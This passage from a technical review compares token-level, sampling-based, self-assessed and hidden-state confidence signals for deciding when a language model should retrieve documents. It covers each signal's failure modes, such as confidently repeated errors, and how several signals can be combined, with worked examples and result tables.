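First-token confidence outperformed agreement in all six combinations of model and test set, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Gabriel and Wang conclude that first-token confidence matches agreement while using about one eleventh of the compute for generating text. Combining the two scores added little.

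This may be partly because ten samples give a coarse measurement. The share of samples that match can take only eleven values, so many questions get the same score. The first-token distribution measures much the same uncertainty more finely.

The study doesn't show that the first token is a better guide than the whole answer, because it left out the product and the minimum of the token probabilities. Its prompt also asked for as few words as possible. If a model instead begins with "The author is", the first-token score only measures confidence in the word "The". And if the model is unsure whether the answer is George H. W. Bush or George W. Bush, the first word is the same either way, so the uncertainty appears later.

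### Lowest Span Confidence

A span score looks for the weakest phrase anywhere in the answer. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, designed theirs as a compromise between the average, which hides short errors, and the minimum, which a single odd token can decide. The method joins tokens into whole words and averages the token probabilities within each word. If qₖ is the result for word k, the score is

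lowest span confidence = the smallest value of (qₖ + qₖ₊₁) / 2

Using whole words matters because two tokens may be two short words or just parts of one word. Using pairs makes a single doubtful word count for less than two in a row. If each token in the earlier example is one word, the pairs score 0.965, 0.625 and 0.645, and the answer takes the lowest score, 0.625. Adding sixteen confident words would not change that. If the word before the doubtful one also had a probability of 0.30, the answer's score would drop to 0.30.

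Qiao and colleagues tested the method on answers from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also used RAGTruth, a collection of 899 answers, summaries and descriptions based on supplied documents. People had marked the unsupported statements in these texts. The table shows how the AUROC changes with the text unit. Each row except the last two uses the lowest-scoring unit of that size.

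| Unit | Four question sets | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.748 | 0.428 |
| One word | 0.786 | 0.375 |
| Two adjacent words | 0.787 | 0.587 |
| Five adjacent words | 0.749 | 0.616 |
| One sentence | 0.692 | 0.671 |
| Two lowest words anywhere | 0.804 | 0.437 |
| Whole answer (perplexity) | 0.639 | 0.473 |

The best span size depended on the kind of text. On the question sets, most of the improvement over the token minimum came from using whole words. A single word did as well as a pair, and the two lowest-scoring words did better when they could come from anywhere in the answer. On the longer RAGTruth texts, one-token and one-word scores did worse than chance, and sentence scores did best.

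The advantage is also smaller on closed-book answers. Two of the four question sets supply a passage with each question, so a wrong answer there may come from misreading the passage. On the other two, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Lowest Span Confidence averages 0.809, compared with 0.790 for the token minimum and 0.743 for perplexity.

Length also complicates these results. The question-set figures in the table count an answer as right if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that this measure favors short answers, which makes any score that treats long answers as risky look better than it is. Lowest Span Confidence treats long answers as risky to some extent. At a threshold that catches 80% of wrong answers, it also flags 30% of the right answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest.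 People labeled the RAGTruth texts, which avoids the overlap problem. But when Qiao and colleagues compared RAGTruth texts of similar length from the same task and model, the text with an error had the higher risk score in only 52% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

Longer spans suit the long chains of reasoning that some models write before answering. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) averages token confidence over a sliding window and scores the chain by its lowest window. A longer chain has more windows, so it is more likely to contain a low one. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines how much the score merely reflects length.

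### Rare names, equivalent wordings and confident errors

The table shows four of these scores for three invented answers. The first is a rare but correct surname split into three tokens, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.98 and 0.99. The second is "Mark Twain", where the model was equally likely to write "Samuel Clemens", so the two words have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99. The third is "Sydney", wrongly given as the capital of Australia with a probability of 0.97.

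| Score | Rare name (right) | Two wordings (right) | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Lowest span | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Every score is highest for the wrong answer. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would retrieve for the two right answers but not for the wrong one.

Lowest Span Confidence is the least likely to flag the rare name, because the later pieces are easy to predict and raise the word's average. The same would happen with a wrong name, because once a model has written the first piece of an uncommon surname, the rest of the spelling is nearly certain whether or not the name is correct. Smoothing therefore reduces false alarms about rare names but also hides some real errors in them.

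When a model is unsure only whether to write "Mark Twain" or "Samuel Clemens", retrieval doesn't help, because both names refer to the same man. First-token confidence also falls, because the probability is split between "Mark" and "Samuel". *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that token entropy uses only tokens, whereas semantic methods compare the meanings of several answers. The probabilities of a single answer don't show that the two names are equivalent.

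Confident falsehoods are the most serious case for a gate because any threshold that lets confident correct answers skip retrieval lets these falsehoods skip it too. Two RAGTruth examples show the difference between an error with a low-confidence phrase and one that is confident throughout. One text stated that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War, but its source said India opposed American involvement. Span confidence was lowest at "opposed Indian", so Lowest Span Confidence placed the text at the 99.9th percentile of risk, while perplexity placed it near the 40th. The other text gave oven instructions for hard-boiled eggs that its sources did not contain, and both scores ranked it among the safest 1%.

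Across RAGTruth, Lowest Span Confidence flagged 9.4% of the texts that contained errors but had an average confidence at least as high as that of a typical correct text. At the same threshold, it flagged 10% of the correct texts, so it detected these high-confidence errors no better than random flagging would.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors in closed-book answers. They chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the surrounding prompt, for example by adding a childlike request for help with a school project, and some of the answers became wrong. At the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold. This happened whether certainty was measured by the probability of the first token, by the margin or by a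 measure based on the meanings of several answers. Many right answers fell below the threshold. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, for errors on facts that the models knew.

The models could give the right answer under another prompt, so these errors are not strictly knowledge gaps. Simhi and colleagues excluded cases where a model has learned something false and assigns it high confidence, so their figures don't show how often a gate would miss those cases.

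## Confidence in meanings, self-assessments and questions

A score based on one answer's token probabilities can indicate doubt when the model is only split between two names for the same person. Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings avoids this error. A system can also ask the model to assess its own answer, or ask it whether it can answer a question before it writes anything. Depending on the method, the system may need extra model calls, token probabilities or access to hidden states.

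### Agreement between repeated answers

When a program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency is the share of those answers that agree. Low self-consistency is a sign of a knowledge gap because a model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such arbitrary errors confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

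Self-consistency looks only at the largest group of answers. Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account:

semantic entropy = −sum over meanings of (share of answers × log of that share)

Suppose a model is sampled ten times for a painter's birthplace and answers Lyon six times, Marseille three times and Nice once. The three terms of the entropy sum are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If three of the six Lyon answers read "Lyon" and the other three "the city of Lyon", counting each wording separately splits them into two groups and raises the entropy to 1.31 nats, which overstates the model's uncertainty about the city.

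| Ten answers | Largest share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon 6, Marseille 3, Nice 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| The same answers, counted by wording | 0.3 | 1.31 |
| Lyon 6, four other cities 1 each | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Lyon 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first and third rows have the same self-consistency, but semantic entropy is higher in the third because the other answers are more scattered.

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy in three steps:

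1. The model writes ten answers at a temperature of 1, a setting that leaves its token probabilities unchanged. It writes one more at a low temperature, which favors the most likely tokens, and this is the answer to be judged.
2. A second language model groups the ten answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1 and calculates the entropy.

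A simpler version counts the answers in each group, as in the example above. It performs about as well and needs no token probabilities.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. But the grouping can be wrong. When some answers gave 1998 as the launch year of a television service and others gave 1 October 1998, the model that grouped the answers put them in separate groups, so the score indicated doubt where there was almost none.

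This method needs much more computation than a plain system because it generates eleven answers instead of one. *U-Space* (2026) counts the separate grouping model as a further burden. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions, so ten answers take 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. The extra computation does not always improve results. In Gabriel and Wang's tests, agreement between ten samples ranked short answers no better than first-token confidence did.

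Agreement also fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If all ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia, self-consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover errors learned from faulty training data.

### Verbalized confidence

A system can get verbalized confidence from any interface that returns text. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a probe call to request a whole number from 0 to 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for a probability below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for one above 0.9. A system can also request the figure along with the answer, which adds a few tokens but no extra call.

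The confidence figures that language models output are often almost constant, so they are of little use for deciding when to retrieve. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven small models gave a confidence of at least 95% on more than 87% of the questions. Offering ten categories instead of a number did not help, and it disrupted the models' answers.

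The small models' hidden states did contain some relevant information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes on these states reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. The near-chance result may depend on the prompt, since stated confidence scored well above chance in Gabriel and Wang's tests of models of similar size.

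The response format also affects how often a model expresses unwarranted certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a number.

Models also tend to rate their own answers too highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected models' confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. These figures should add up to 100%. When the prompt presented the answers as the user's, the average total was between about 135% and 243%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When it presented them as the model's own, the total was between 198% and 315%. A gate normally uses the model's confidence in its own answer,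 so its figures are the more inflated ones. Presenting the answer as someone else's might reduce the inflation, but lower figures do not necessarily rank answers better.

Verbalized confidence is likely to miss falsehoods the model is strongly committed to, because the model will probably report high confidence in them too.

### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a token probability to measure the model's self-assessment. Their prompt repeats the question, adds the model's answer and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. It is more informative than the chosen option alone, because the model would usually answer "True" whether the probability was 0.97 or 0.62.

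Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than ranking. Instruction tuning can also change calibration.

Another version shows the model five of its sampled answers before asking whether one of them is correct. If the question is who the third US president was, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model is then asked whether Monroe is right. This combines repeated answers with self-assessment in a single prompt. It improved results on every short-answer task but helped less with code and long mathematical solutions.

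Farquhar and colleagues gave P(True) a list of samples drawn the same way as those for semantic entropy, and up to 20 solved examples. Its average AUROC was 0.698, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy. The model's judgment of the samples was therefore a weaker signal than a direct calculation of how much their meanings differed.

The basic version of P(True) adds one probe call that needs to produce only one token. The version with a list also needs the sampled answers. Neither version is likely to catch a falsehood the model has firmly learned, because the same model writes and assesses the answer.

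P(True) also requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not return. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities when Claude models are used through OpenAI's software library. For OpenAI's own models, the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do not support log-probabilities.

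Such interfaces still allow verbalized confidence, self-consistency and the counting version of semantic entropy, but the Claude route has other restrictions. It returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Its newer models don't accept temperatures below 1, which rules out the low-temperature answer that Farquhar and colleagues use.

### Internal Confidence

All the scores so far require at least one draft answer, which the system discards if it then retrieves documents. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, score the question before the model writes anything. Their method, Internal Confidence, has four steps:

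1. A prompt asks whether the model can answer the question accurately and allows only "Yes" or "No" as a reply.
2. The model processes this prompt once without generating text. This produces a hidden state for every token at every layer.
3. The program converts each hidden state into scores for "Yes" and "No", then rescales them into two probabilities that sum to 1. The first of these is P(Yes). For example, raw scores of 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No" give a P(Yes) of 0.73.
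4. The program averages these values across layers and tokens, with the largest weights at the last layer and last token.

The weight falls with the distance d from that position:

weight ∝ exp(−α × d²)

Chen and colleagues set α to 1. The last layer then gets a weight of 0.72, the second-to-last 0.27 and the third-to-last 0.01, and tokens are weighted the same way. Multiplying the layer weight by the token weight gives the last token at the last layer 52% of the total. The other three combinations of the last two layers and last two tokens share another 45%.

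The value at the last layer and last token is called the "top-right" reading, after its position on a grid of layers and tokens. It comes from the model's ordinary output probabilities, so it is available through any interface that returns them. The full method needs hidden states. That method already combines many readings, but they all come from one run on one prompt and measure the same self-assessment.

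The reason to combine the readings is that the top-right one is not always the best. For Llama-8B on school mathematics problems, the most informative hidden state was at layer 27, before the last layer. Finding the best position requires questions with known answers. Chen and colleagues avoid needing them by keeping the center fixed and including its neighbors.

They compared the scores on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the AUROC averaged over their three models, which have 3.8, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

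| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-right reading | 0.627 | 0.599 | 0.536 |
| Unweighted average of readings | 0.657 | 0.583 | 0.586 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.684 | 0.605 | 0.621 |
| Improbability of the question's tokens | 0.589 | 0.519 | 0.654 |

Internal Confidence beat the top-right reading on all three averages, though only slightly on SciQ. The gain came from the two larger models. For the smallest model, both scores averaged 0.598, and the top-right reading was slightly ahead on TriviaQA and SciQ. It was also slightly ahead for Llama-8B on SciQ, at 0.584 against 0.581. Internal Confidence had a worse average ECE than the top-right reading for the smallest model, at 0.127 against 0.075, although Chen and colleagues describe it as consistently better calibrated.

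On mathematics, a much simpler score did better than either. It adds up how improbable each token of the question is under the model, without asking the model anything. Because it is a sum, longer questions get higher scores. Perplexity, which removes the effect of length, had an AUROC of only about 0.54 on the same problems, so the sum may have worked mainly because longer problems are harder.

For Qwen-14B, the next table compares Internal Confidence with scores that need a generated answer. The last column gives the range of times per question in seconds, from the fastest question set to the slowest.

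| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.769 | 0.703 | 0.685 | 2.5–25 |
| Perplexity | 0.751 | 0.715 | 0.655 | 5.6–13 |
| P(True) | 0.652 | 0.604 | 0.652 | 22–23 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.723 | 0.663 | 0.600 | 133–152 |

The product of token probabilities ranked questions better than Internal Confidence on all three sets, including GSM8K, although according to the paper's text Internal Confidence had the best AUROC there. The timings are rough, since the product and perplexity use the same token probabilities from a single answer, yet the product took more than twice as long as perplexity on GSM8K and less than half as long on TriviaQA.

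The time saved also depends on whether the gate retrieves. If it does, Internal Confidence has saved the system from writing a draft it would have discarded. If it doesn't, the model has to write the closed-book answer anyway, and getting the answer's token probabilities takes almost no extra computation. Internal Confidence is therefore most useful when the gate retrieves often or when answers are long.

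This approach works poorly on common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, the top-right reading had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.43, meaning it tended to give higher confidence to questions the models got wrong than to those they got right. The most useful hidden states were at lower layers, so Chen and colleagues used 100 questions with known answers to move the center of the weights. Internal Confidence then scored 0.56 to 0.63, but it now required labeled data.

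### Trained detectors

An operator who has questions with known answers can train a classifier to detect knowledge gaps from the model's internal state. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a model to predict the share that would be right. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864.

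A detector trained only on trivia scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on Python programs and 0.606 on predicting missing words in stories. Adding training examples from those tasks raised the last two scores to 0.881 and 0.853. The detector was often poorly calibrated on tasks it had not seen.

P(IK) also changed when the researchers added documents, although its training had used only questions without them. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% after they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

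Jin and Lu (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking*, use a smaller detector that takes as input the hidden state at the model's middle layer just before the first token of the answer. They trained it on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions that the model had answered correctly and 1,000 that it had answered incorrectly. Once trained, the detector needs one pass over the question and no sampled answers.

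Jin and Lu also run the detector with a retrieved passage in the prompt and count the passage as helpful if confidence rises. This comes closer to measuring the gain from retrieval than closed-book confidence does, but it requires running the search first. A rise in confidence also doesn't prove that the answer has improved, since a misleading passage could raise confidence in a wrong answer.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, argue that hidden states contain too much that is irrelevant to the question. In their plots, the presence of retrieved documents separated the hidden states clearly, whereas correctness did not. Their detector uses gradients. A gradient describes how each of the model's parameters would have to change to reduce some measure of error. GRADE works in four steps:

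1. It chooses an error measure. The version that runs before an answer exists uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities after the question. The version that runs afterwards uses the improbability of the model's own answer.
2. At each layer, it calculates the gradient and estimates how many independent directions of change it contains. In the before-answer version, three equally strong directions count as 3, while strengths of 10, 1 and 1 count as 1.2.
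3. It divides this number by the same measure for the hidden states, which reduces the effect of input length.
4. A classifier turns the ratios from all layers into a prediction of whether the model can answer the question.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. HotpotQA contains questions that require several facts. The hidden-state detector is the same type as Jin and Lu's.

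| Detector | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence, as tested | 0.663 | 0.702 | 0.636 |
| Trained on hidden states | 0.742 | 0.829 | 0.802 |
| GRADE, before the answer | 0.870 | 0.896 | 0.819 |
| GRADE, after the answer | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.868 |

These figures overstate the advantage over Internal Confidence. The trained detectors learned from questions in the same set, while Internal Confidence uses no training. Wang and colleagues also describe their Internal Confidence baseline as a reading from the last layer and last token, so they may have tested only the top-right reading and not the weighted average.

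GRADE's before-answer version did best on the two sets of simple factual questions, but its accuracy fell noticeably when Wang and colleagues trained it on one set and tested it on the other. The after-answer version transferred better. Adding documents to prompts can also cause problems for detectors. On HotpotQA, when the training prompts had no documents and the test prompts did, the hidden-state detector scored 0.673 and GRADE scored 0.842.

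The before-answer version of GRADE needs a forward pass through the model and then a backward pass to calculate the gradients. The after-answer version also needs the answer. Both need access to the model's weights, so they can't run through an ordinary commercial interface. For any trained detector, the operator must also collect answers from the model and grade them, and probably has to do so again after replacing the model or moving to a new kind of question.

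### When the same error appears every time

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well several of these signals identify repeated errors. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. The table gives the AUROC for separating errors from correct answers, averaged over two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

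| Signal | Errors that varied | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained detector, different question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Trained detector, same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy is bound to fail on the repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues selected errors whose meaning did not vary between samples. Many correct answers do vary, which pushes semantic entropy's score below chance. P(True) and the trained detectors do better because they use information other than agreement between samples. The trained detectors also had an advantage in the second column, because every error in their training data for it was of the repeated kind.

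A second language model can help because different models rarely repeat the same errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed the first model's answer to a second model, trained a detector on the second model's hidden states and averaged its score with that of the first model's detector. On self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 for detectors trained on a different question set.

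Some of this improvement may come from using a stronger model. In one test, a detector using the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, which had written the answers, scored 0.825. A detector using the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the Qwen detector, so the combination added little. A detector using Llama-3.2-3B scored only 0.813 alone, but combining it with the Qwen detector raised the score to 0.845, so the weaker detector had information that the stronger one lacked.

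## The argument for combining several levels

Each confidence score described so far misses some knowledge gaps. The argument that a gate will do better with scores from several levels has four premises:

1. The levels respond to different kinds of failure.
2. Their errors are not strongly correlated.
3. A developer can find a rule that weights them well.
4. The rule still works on the questions and the model that the system meets in use.

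### Different levels, different failures

Agreement in meaning among sampled answers can make up for a token score that is low only because the model could use either of two names for the same person, and a span score can reveal a doubtful phrase that an average hides. But Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoCoA* that agreement discards the probabilities the model computed.

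Scores from different levels do disagree in practice. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, gave models multiple-choice questions about images and compared the token probability of the chosen option with the probability that the model stated for it. They report frequent mismatches, including high stated confidence in options with a low token probability. The argument for combining levels requires such mismatches, but they don't prove it, because a random number would also differ from the token probability without helping a gate decide when to retrieve.

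The main objection to combining levels is that they all come from the same model and training history. If the model has firmly learned a falsehood, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the falsehood can score high at every level, and no sensible rule for combining high scores would produce a low one.

Such false beliefs limit how well any combination can perform. Suppose they make up 30% of a model's knowledge gaps and get the same scores as right answers at every level. Even if a combination perfectly separates the other 70% from right answers, the AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and adding more levels can't raise it.

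Combining levels can still help when a gap appears at one level and not at another. When a gap appears at no level, a system can add a signal from outside the model. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses counts from the model's training text. It retrieves if the question mentions something rare in that text, or if the answer links two names that never occur together there. This could catch an invented link between a person and a university. It would probably not catch the Sydney error, because "Sydney" and "Australia" often occur together.

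*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a signal from outside the model by measuring how well the document collection covers the names in the model's reasoning. Poor coverage is an ambiguous sign for a gate because the model may not know an obscure name, but a search of the same collection may not find much about it either.

### What correlated errors cost

A simple model with two signals shows how much correlation matters. The signals are equally good at separating knowledge gaps from questions the language model can answer. Within each group of questions, both signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. Each signal's mean differs between the two groups by d, called the separation.

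When a gate adds the signals, the group averages are 2d apart and the variance of the sum is 2 + 2r. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

separation of the sum = 2d / √(2 + 2r) = d × √(2 / (1 + r))

AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A single signal with an AUROC of 0.70 has a separation of 0.74. The table shows how well two such signals perform together.

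| Correlation r | Separation of the sum | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Adding more signals of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them reaches only 0.77, the same as two independent signals.

In *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, Bansal and Pepe (2011) used this model to study blood tests for disease. Their baseline test also had an AUROC of 0.70. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people, it detected 18.3% of cases. Adding an equally good, independent test raised that to 27.6%, and adding an independent test with an AUROC of 0.60 raised it only to 20.6%. They call the improvement "surprisingly small".

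Confidence scores are unlikely to be independent, because a hard question tends to lower all of them. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a study of stomach tests, found in simulations that the potential gain from combining measurements dwindled at correlations of 0.7 and above. If confidence scores are that closely correlated, adding a second one is hardly worth the extra computation.

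However, a published correlation can make two signals look more redundant than they are. The r in the formula is the correlation within each group, while a correlation over all questions also reflects how well both signals separate the groups. If half the questions are knowledge gaps, two signals with an AUROC of 0.90 that are unrelated within each group still have an overall correlation of 0.45. Researchers therefore need to measure the correlation separately for right and wrong answers.

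The model also leaves out a good deal:

- Real scores are often far from normal. Stated confidence clusters on a few values, and semantic entropy is exactly zero whenever all the samples agree.
- The correlation may differ between the groups. In the journal version of their paper (2013), Bansal and Pepe found that a fairly weak signal can help a lot if it is highly correlated with the main one in only one group.
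- A single correlation is an average, so it can hide a cluster of false beliefs on which every signal fails.
- The AUROC here is for finding knowledge gaps, and retrieval does not improve the answer to all of them.

### Choosing the weights

Adding a bad signal can make a gate worse. If a gate adds a worthless, independent signal to one with an AUROC of 0.70, the distance between the groups stays the same but the variance doubles. The separation therefore falls from d to d/√2, and the AUROC falls to 0.64.

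Better weights prevent this. If the two signals have separations d₁ and d₂, the best weights under the same assumptions are proportional to

weight of signal 1: d₁ − r × d₂

weight of signal 2: d₂ − r × d₁

An uninformative signal that is independent of the others gets a weight of zero. A signal with an AUROC of 0.60 gets a weight close to zero if it has a correlation of 0.5 with a signal at 0.70. It beats chance on its own but adds almost nothing to the stronger signal, and weighting the two equally would lower the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.67.

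The formula can also give a signal a negative weight. A signal that is uninformative on its own but has a correlation of 0.7 with the main one can raise the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.77, because subtracting it removes noise. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* uses answer length this way to correct token scores.

However, a developer doesn't know d₁, d₂ or r, so they have to estimate the weights from questions with known answers. The study of stomach tests found that small samples made the weights vary widely. Bansal and Pepe warn that searching for signals that work well together is worthwhile only with large samples.

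A developer with little data can restrict the rule's weights. Dang and colleagues allow only weights above zero, so a fluke in the sample can't turn high confidence into evidence of a knowledge gap. This restriction also rules out subtracting a signal such as length. Equal weights need no fitting and work well if the signals are about equally good, but the developer has to know that they are.

Weights also depend on what they are fitted to predict. Dang and colleagues fit theirs to predict whether the answer is right, whereas Guo and colleagues choose the weights that make the combined score correlate best with the benefit of retrieval. The second approach suits a gate better but requires running the sample questions both with and without retrieval.

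### Sums, logistic regression and products

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Guo and colleagues calculate one after each step of a model's reasoning:

uncertainty = α × stated uncertainty + β × uncertainty about names + γ × disagreement

The second term measures how well the documents cover the names. For the third, the model writes three alternative continuations, but only at steps that a word such as "therefore" marks as critical. The whole score adds 8% to the computation for reasoning, whereas full semantic entropy adds 500% to 2,000%.

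A sum only makes sense if its terms have comparable scales. Semantic entropy over ten samples can reach 2.3 and P(True) can't exceed 1, so in an unscaled sum the entropy would usually dominate.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability:

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)))

A developer fits the weights w and the constant b to graded answers. If the signals are normally distributed, with the same spread and correlation for correct and incorrect answers, no other rule ranks answers better. Dang and colleagues use five inputs: token confidence, stated confidence, how closely those two match, the margin between the top two options, and the negative entropy over all options. They convert the first three to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the ends of the scale, so 0.90 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6.

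*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a similar formula for deciding when to retrieve. It combines semantic entropy with the output of a consistency classifier and a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over its context. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final answers.

In a sum, a low token probability counts the same whether or not the samples agree. Vashurin and colleagues argue that it should count for more when they disagree, so CoCoA multiplies the two signals:

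CoCoA uncertainty = u × average of (1 − sᵢ)

The first factor, u, is an uncertainty score for the answer shown to the user, such as −log of its probability. The second is computed from additional sampled answers. A small language model rates each sample's similarity to the shown answer from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is the rating for sample i.

For example, an answer with a probability of 0.50 has a u of 0.69. If the other samples are mostly rewordings, the average disagreement might be 0.05 and the product 0.03. If many of them name different people, the disagreement might be 0.40 and the product 0.28. The product therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same token score.

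Vashurin and colleagues derive the formula from minimum Bayes risk, which chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss. They define the loss between the shown answer and an alternative as u × (1 − similarity), and averaging this loss over the samples gives CoCoA. The derivation explains what the score measures, but it can't justify the multiplication, which is already in the definition of the loss.

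Multiplying the two factors is practical because a product needs no weights. Doubling u doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. In their tests, adding the factors worked less well than multiplying them. But their sum had no weights, and −log of a long answer's probability can be many times larger than the disagreement, which never exceeds 1. A sum with tuned weights might have come closer.

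The product also has a weakness, since either factor can cancel the other. If a model gives the same wrong answer in varied wordings, the token score may indicate uncertainty, but disagreement is near zero, so the product is too. CoCoA can't distinguish this case from a right answer in varied wordings.

### Any low score, or all of them

A gate can also give each signal its own threshold and combine the decisions, so the signals don't need a common scale. An "any" rule retrieves if at least one signal falls below its threshold, and an "all" rule retrieves only if every signal does.

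Suppose a user asks who designed a footbridge in a small town, and the model answers "Ilse Brandt". The lowest span confidence is 0.55, and nine of ten samples name her. With both thresholds at 0.70, only the span confidence is too low, so the "any" rule triggers retrieval and the "all" rule does not. If Brandt did design the bridge, the span confidence was low only because her surname is rare, and the search was unnecessary. But the "all" rule misses a knowledge gap if the answer is a mistake that the model keeps repeating.

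The table shows the same trade-off over many questions, assuming that each signal flags 70% of the gaps and 30% of the questions the model can answer, and that the signals are independent within each group.

| Rule | Gaps flagged | Answerable questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 70% | 30% |
| Any of two low | 91% | 51% |
| All of two low | 49% | 9% |

The comparison is fair if the thresholds are set so that each rule flags 30% of the answerable questions. If the signals are also normally distributed, the "any" rule then catches 78% of the gaps and the "all" rule catches 77%. Adding the scores catches 83%, because a sum also uses how far each score is from its threshold.

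The choice between "any" and "all" depends on how retrieval affects the answers. When retrieval rarely harms them, as with Dong and colleagues' small pool of passages, a needless search does little damage and an "any" rule is reasonable. Retrieval from their Wikipedia index harmed more answers, which favors more caution about retrieving.

An "any" rule raises more false alarms as the number of scores grows. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how FLARE applies such a rule within a single level, to the tokens of each drafted sentence. If each token of a correct sentence had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a 20-token sentence would have a 33% chance of at least one.

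### Costly signals last

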